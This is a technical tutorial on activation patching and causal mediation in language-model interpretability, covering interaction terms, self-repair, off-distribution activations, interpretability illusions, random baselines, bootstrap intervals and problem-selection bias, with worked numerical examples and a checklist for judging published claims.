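Inserting the output of head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) into a run that lacks the necessary information raises the outcome by 2.6, more than for any other head. Replacing that output in a normal run lowers the outcome by only 0.3, because the other routes compensate for most of the loss. Replacing the output of L9H6 in a normal run even improves the answer.

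L8H6 and L5H5 show the reverse. Their outputs have almost no effect in a run whose other activations come from a prompt with no repeated name, but they have a large effect in the normal run. A search by pure effect would miss L8H6, and a search by total effect would rank L9H6 third from last.

These are averages over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across pairs was larger than the average. A head's average may therefore not describe its effect on most individual prompts.

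### Groups of components

Ablating several components together brings in interactions among them. For two components A and B, let Y(∅) be the output of the normal run and Y(A) the output with A replaced. Then

Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = TIE(A) + TIE(B) + cross(A, B),

where cross(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅). Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend this to any number of components by adding a term for every group of two or more. Ten components have 1,013 such groups and 26 have about 67 million, so nobody can measure every term for a realistic circuit.

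The cross term is positive when removing either component makes the other matter more, as with a backup, and negative when it makes the other matter less, as when one component relies on the other's output. The signs are reversed for a single component, where a backup produces a negative interaction.

In the greater-than task, with layers numbered from 0, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the outcome by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum by a cross term of 0.216. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs mostly as a chain, but a pure chain would make every cross term negative. Because this one is positive, the two MLPs evidently have partly overlapping functions.

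The largest group effect came from ablating every head in the name-completion task. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the outcome by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was also smaller with all heads ablated in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. When the circuit was intact, these heads helped the model, and ablating them lowered the outcome by 1.44. When the circuit was ablated, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the outcome by about 1.1.

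This matters for circuit faithfulness. Ablating everything outside the circuit gives a loss of 1.44, but this result doesn't reveal that the same heads can have the opposite effect. An analyst also can't use it to predict what happens when the circuit itself is removed.

### Self-repair

A component can also have a small total effect because later layers compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They measured two effects of a layer's output on the top token's logit. The direct effect is what the output contributes when all later layers keep their ordinary values. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

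The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also damage later layers. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 3 would lower the logit by only about 0.9.

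Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, since this model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), then found self-repair for single heads and across ordinary training text. They describe it as imperfect and noisy, and trace part of it to a small set of neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

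Later studies separate the responses more clearly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51. The rest came from heads that normally reduce support for the answer and did so less after the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. When it ablated heads one at a time, the probability that a backup head scored above a randomly chosen non-backup head was 0.60, little better than chance. When it first removed the three heads that copy the name, the probability rose to 0.94.

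Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component disappears. On their account, some later components always work against it, and ablation merely releases them. To test this, they varied the strength λ of a signal instead of deleting it. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at −1 it has its value from a prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. If a later component responds in proportion, its contribution is

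E(λ) = own + γλ.

For example, with own = 0 and γ = −1, the component lowers the outcome by 1 in the normal run and has no effect at λ = 0. Removing the signal therefore undoes this reduction without changing how the component works. The effect of a true backup would instead stay flat until the signal became weak, and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues used true-or-false questions and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. But they chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not be typical. As they acknowledge, the test shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out smooth curves other than a straight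 line. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1.

The two explanations have different consequences for mediation. In the invented cases below, a component contributes 3 directly.

| What later layers do | Direct effect of the component | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always cancel 2 of the 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supply 2 only if the component fails to | 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

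In the second case, the small total effect is accurate because the later layers cancel most of the component's contribution in normal runs too. The direct effect overstates the component's importance. In the third case, the component normally supplies the full 3, and the total effect is small because the analyst's intervention triggers a replacement that doesn't occur in normal runs.

A fully proportional response would produce no interaction, so it cannot explain the value of −2.281 for L9H9. The results are compatible if later layers respond in proportion to small changes but not to large ones. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of statements that differed in only one asserted fact, while the prompts used to measure L9H9 differed in all their names.

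### Removing interaction or reporting it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating it as information about how components depend on one another, rather than trying to avoid it by reporting only pure indirect effects or using nearly identical prompts. Pure indirect effects miss heads such as L8H6, and nearly identical prompts hide some of the heads that detect repetition. Only methods that search through combinations of components are guaranteed to control for every interaction, and such a search is impossible for large models.

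This is sound advice for reporting, because the two indirect effects have different uses. The total indirect effect predicts what happens if someone replaces the component in a working model, while the pure one shows what the component can do without the rest. The case is weaker for interpretation, because a component's interaction does not identify which other components it interacts with. Three of the heads that the earlier study had labelled as backups have negative interactions, which suggests redundancy, but their effects hardly change when the researchers ablate the main name-copying heads. The sign is also ambiguous, since it is positive both for heads that detect repetition and for heads that push towards the wrong name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could distinguish these cases because the circuit was already well understood, which is rarely true of arithmetic circuits in large models.

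Interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose the four cells contain probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The interaction is 0.06 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.02. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because one change doubles the probability, the other triples it, and both together multiply it by six. Reports should state the scale, and comparisons between components should use the same one.

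### Measuring it with four runs

For one component and one pair of prompts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on prompt 0 and on prompt 1, and save the component's activation from each.
2. Run prompt 0 again with the activation from prompt 1.
3. Run prompt 1 again with the activation from prompt 0.
4. Read the same outcome from all four runs and calculate the pure direct effect, both indirect effects and the interaction.
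5. Repeat for every pair, and report the spread as well as the average, because interactions of +3 and −3 average to zero.

The analyst can reuse the two ordinary runs for every component. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per pair if the analyst patches in both directions, and 146 if the analyst patches in only one.

For result-changing swaps, if the outcome rises when the prompt changes, the most common patterns suggest the following readings.

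| Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The component adds its effect whatever the other routes carry | Find out what it carries |
| Large | Negative | Other routes can supply much of the same information | Ablate it together with likely backups |
| Near zero | Positive | It matters only alongside other information from the new prompt | Ablate it together with components that may depend on it |
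| Near zero | Near zero | It has little net effect for this pair | Measure its direct effect and try a more distant swap |

The last row needs the extra test because if later layers always cancel a contribution, it won't show up in the four runs. Path patching along the direct route to the output can reveal it by holding the later layers at their ordinary values.

When the interaction is large, a second set of four runs can test a suspected partner: a normal run, a run with each component ablated separately, and a run with both ablated. An analyst who screens components first should keep any with a large pure indirect effect or a large total indirect effect. Screening by total indirect effect alone would have dropped L9H6, and screening by pure indirect effect alone would have dropped L8H6.

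## Checking an estimate before relying on it

An analyst can draw the wrong conclusion from patching experiments even when the code is correct. The inserted activation may be one that the network never produces, or the measured effect may be no larger than that of a randomly chosen component. A further experiment can detect most of these problems.

### Zero, an average or another prompt's value

Suppose that half of all sums need a carry, that a head outputs 12 on those sums and 10 on the rest, and that later layers multiply this output by 3. On a sum with a carry, the three usual ways of replacing the head's output give very different effects.

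| Replacement | New value | Fall in the output | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 36 | removes everything, including the 10 common to all sums |
| Average over sums | 11 | 3 | hides whether there is a carry |
| Value from a sum without a carry | 10 | 6 | signals that there is no carry |

The head's estimated effect is six times as large under zero ablation as under the swap between prompts. Most of the difference comes from the constant 10, which is the same whether or not there is a carry. A component with a large effect under zero ablation and little effect under the other two methods probably supplies a constant that later layers depend on.

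An average also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In *All for One*, averages over other sums worked, but averages over random text did not. Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the failure to activations unlike those the model normally receives. For questions about operands, the value from another valid sum is usually the best replacement, because it corresponds to a specific change in the problem.

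### Activations the model never produces

If the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly spaced around a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no digit. Swapping individual entries of an activation can also produce a point that represents no number. For example, on a circle of radius 1 that repeats every 100 numbers, 0 is at (1, 0) and 25 is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from 0 and the second from 25 gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it is off the circle.

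*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activations in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from learned features, and distributed alignment search.

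A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate part of the network that is normally silent. In an example from the paper, a small network has two natural activations for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value rises to 0.5. The network now answers A, but only because of a unit that no natural A activates.

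Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and testing whether the effect survives. The effect disappears in this example, but the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural As, which the network doesn't classify as an A. An intervention can therefore fail the test because the mixture itself is unnatural.

Distance from natural activations is an unreliable warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to find out which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, they compared successful interventions that worked through a hidden pathway with successful ones that did not. The probability that the hidden-pathway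 case was further from its nearest natural activation was 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and type of pathway. Discarding the most distant activations would therefore often have removed interventions that did not use a hidden pathway and kept ones that did.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test usually identified pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

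In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons, so this kind of error appears to be rare. But the same test detected at most 2.6 per cent of successes that relied on planted pathways which kept every neuron in range, so it would miss nearly all natural cases of that kind. None of the tasks involved arithmetic.

Grant and colleagues also modified distributed alignment search to penalize unnatural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without reducing the success rate. They acknowledge that a smaller shift does not guarantee that the intervention avoids hidden pathways.

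### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Patching one direction within an activation can produce the predicted answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

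In ordinary runs, the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the direction in which the first two units rise together changes their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the new values are (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the number, but the third unit is still 1. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first unit to activate the second.

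Replacing both units in full reveals the problem, because the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) but the output stays at 1. When a direction inside a component has a much larger effect than the whole component, the difference therefore needs an explanation.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that encode which of two names comes first, then removed the part of each direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero. In the table, a fall of more than 100 per cent in the logit difference means the model gives the other name the higher logit on average.

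| What they replaced in layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

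Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information, not illusions, and consider the 4.2 per cent success rate a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because each of several components can contribute part of a signal without changing the answer by itself.

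Wu and colleagues also show that the test of removing the ignored part can reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. When they apply the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect survives. This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length.

| Direction patched | Full direction | Ignored part removed | Then rescaled to length 1 |
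|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units together | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps more of its effect than the genuine one. With rescaling, both keep their full effect, because the output depends on only one direction in this network. The test is therefore useless here, although it can be informative in GPT-2, where later layers read many directions. Comparing the direction with the whole component is simpler and works in both networks.

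Both sides found a strong direction in the residual stream, so the dispute does not undermine every result from distributed alignment search. How the analyst trains the search also matters. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

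Testing on new examples will not reveal a hidden pathway that also works on those examples. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the search's successes came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to less than 5 per cent. When the researchers excluded the directions that carry the genuine signal, the search still succeeded in some cases, and the penalty did not stop it from using planted pathways.

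### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map. A more flexible map can find values that a rotation misses, but it can also do the calculation itself instead of the model.

Suppose an untrained network has a hidden value of 0.3 on 1 + 1 and 2.2 on 2 + 1, and a value of 7.5 happens to make its later layers output "3". An analyst wants to show that the hidden value contains the first operand. A flexible map can describe 0.3 as "first operand 1, label A" and 2.2 as "first operand 2, label B". Replacing the first operand in the 1 + 1 run with the one from 2 + 1 gives "first operand 2, label A". No ordinary run has this description, so the map can translate it into any unused hidden value, including 7.5. The network then outputs 3, as the hypothesis predicts, although it has never learned to add.

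*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on name completion in language models with random weights.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result, but only by assuming that the network stores the value linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with lower accuracy and a complex one with higher accuracy. An analyst can still run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and on a deliberately wrong algorithm. If these searches succeed about as often as the main experiment, its success rate is weak evidence about the trained model. The complexity of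 the simplest successful map can also be informative, even when a complex map always succeeds, because Sutter and colleagues needed less complex maps to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed.

### Random components and random activations

Removing almost any large set of heads will damage a model, so the effect of removing a particular set needs a comparison. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) looked for heads that support written reasoning in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, using 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP collection.

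In one study, researchers copied attention head outputs from runs with written reasoning into runs that gave only an answer, and selected the heads that moved the model's output most towards that of the reasoning run. When they set the outputs of those heads to zero, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 65.6 per cent to zero.

The result is less striking when compared with the controls. One control used the same number of heads, chosen at random. For another, the researchers inserted random activations in place of real ones and kept the heads that scored best. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 32. Where it gives two numbers, they come from two ways of scoring the heads.

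| Heads set to zero | With written reasoning | Answer only | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen with real activations | 0 or 2 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 3 |
| Chosen with another problem's activations | 3 or 2 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 6 |
| Chosen with random activations | 4 or 9 | 2 or 4 | 6 or 2 |
| Chosen completely at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Random heads account for a loss of 9 problems, and heads chosen with random activations for a loss of 17 or 12. Dura and colleagues point out that the random-activation condition tends to select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance, so it is not a purely random baseline. This makes it a stricter control, which helps separate heads that matter for reasoning from heads that are just easy to disrupt.

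An exact McNemar test can show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2026) uses this test to compare models' answers on paired versions of programs. The test counts only the problems that the model solves under one condition but not the other. With the headline set of heads removed, the model solves nothing, so all 12 problems it solves in the random-head condition count in the same direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 2 × (½)¹², or about 0.0005. In the matching random-activation condition, the model solves 4 problems, so the probability is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. These results are good evidence that the selected heads matter more than average, but weak evidence that they matter more than other sensitive heads.

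When the model answered without written reasoning, removing heads chosen with random activations hurt performance about as much as removing the targeted ones. Removing the targeted heads also led the model to drop the phrase "The answer is" or copy material from the solved example. Testing the model on a task that only requires repeating a number in the same format would show how much of the drop in performance is unrelated to reasoning, much as number retrieval did in the GPT-J experiments.

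Random heads should also come from the same layers as the targeted heads, since around 70 to 76 per cent of the targeted heads were in the middle layers and few were in the early ones. Dura and colleagues selected heads and removed them on the same set of problems. Using a different set for each step would be a further improvement.

### How much the estimate varies

An average effect is an estimate from a sample of problems, and a bootstrap shows how much it could change with a different sample. Suppose that a patch raises the logit difference by 5 in 4 of 20 problem pairs and has no effect in the other 16. The average effect is 1.0. To find a 95 per cent interval:

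1. Draw 20 pairs at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average effect in this new sample.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the averages.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent.

The interval here runs from 0.25 to 2.0. With 200 pairs and the same proportion of large effects, it would be about 0.7 to 1.3. No pair has an effect close to 1.0, so the analyst should also look at the individual effects. If the four large effects all come from sums with carries, separate averages for sums with and without carries would be more informative.

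Real effects can vary considerably between pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a fall of 3.68 after ablating every head in GPT-2 small, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.15 over 1,000 pairs. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between pairs. With 50 pairs, the interval would have been about plus or minus 0.7.

The bootstrap should resample the units the analyst wants to generalise over. If 300 pairs come from six question templates, resampling pairs treats the templates as fixed. Resampling whole templates better shows how the result would change with new wording, although six is few for this purpose. To compare two components, the analyst should calculate the difference between their effects within each resample, since both effects come from the same pairs.

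Selecting a circuit adds another source of variation. If the threshold is 0.050 and two connections have average effects of 0.051 and 0.049, a slightly different sample can reverse which one enters the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the whole selection process on 100 bootstrap samples. They also varied the prompts, the strength of the corruption and the settings of the method. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on name completion, verb agreement and the greater-than task.

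They found that exact effects already varied considerably from prompt to prompt, that gradient estimates added more noise, and that the resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change. They used the same overlap measure as de Varda and colleagues. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have 140 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is 60 / 140, or 0.43. Both circuits might still reproduce the model's answers, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is stable. It helps to report how often each component appears across the resamples.

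Learned searches can also give different results between runs. Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and random seed on a different GPU, and several of their detection scores changed by up to 0.21. They therefore report averages over many configurations. A result from one search should at least hold when the search is repeated with a few new seeds.

### Problems the model already solves

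Studies often keep only the problems that the model answers correctly, because it is hard to explain how a model reaches the correct answer from problems it gets wrong. The remaining problems can be much easier than the original set.

Suppose an analyst tests 100 sums, half of them with carries. The model solves 48 of the 50 without carries and 12 of the 50 with them. Among these solved sums, a patch produces the predicted answer in 45 without carries and 3 with them. The patch's overall success rate is therefore 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent. However, its success rate is 94 per cent without carries and only 25 per cent with them, so giving the two kinds of sum equal weight lowers the overall rate to 59 per cent. This lower rate applies to all 100 sums only if the patch would work as often on the unsolved sums of each kind as on the solved ones.

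Requiring correct answers on both prompts in a pair makes the imbalance worse. If errors are independent, 92 per cent of pairs in which neither prompt involves a carry remain, compared with 6 per cent of pairs in which both do.

The same issue affects the faithfulness scores in *All for One*. For A − B + C in Llama 3, the score leaves out the roughly 70 per cent of problems that the full model gets wrong, so it cannot show whether the restricted model makes the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would be useful evidence that both models use the same method.

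Selecting problems that produce a failure causes the opposite bias. Abdelsalam and colleagues studied programs whose comments or names conflict with what the code does, and kept a pair only if it caused a conflict in at least one of their four models. If each model independently failed on 20 per cent of all candidate pairs, at least one would fail on 59 per cent of them, and each model's failure rate on the kept pairs would be 34 per cent.

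Analysts should report how many problems they discarded and give separate results for easy and hard problems. They can also include the problems the model got wrong by using the model's own answer as the target, as de Varda and colleagues did for number words.

### Judging a published claim

1. Find the formula, the base prompt and the replacement activation. Without these, the size of the effect has no clear meaning.
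2. Check whether the answer changed to the one that the hypothesis predicts, or merely changed.
3. See whether the effect survives a different replacement, especially if the study used only zeros.
4. If the study patched a direction, compare its effect with that of the whole component.
5. If the study learned the direction or map, look for results on new problems, with new seeds and in an untrained network.
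6. Compare the effect with that of equally many components from the same layers, including ones that are sensitive to random activations. Then look for a test on an unrelated task.
7. Look for an interval over problem pairs or templates, and for evidence that the same components appear when the analysis is repeated.
8. Find out how many problems the researchers discarded and whether the claim extends to them.
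9. Compare the wording of the claim with the experiment. An intervention that controls an answer shows that the model can respond to it, which is weaker than showing that the model normally finds the answer that way.
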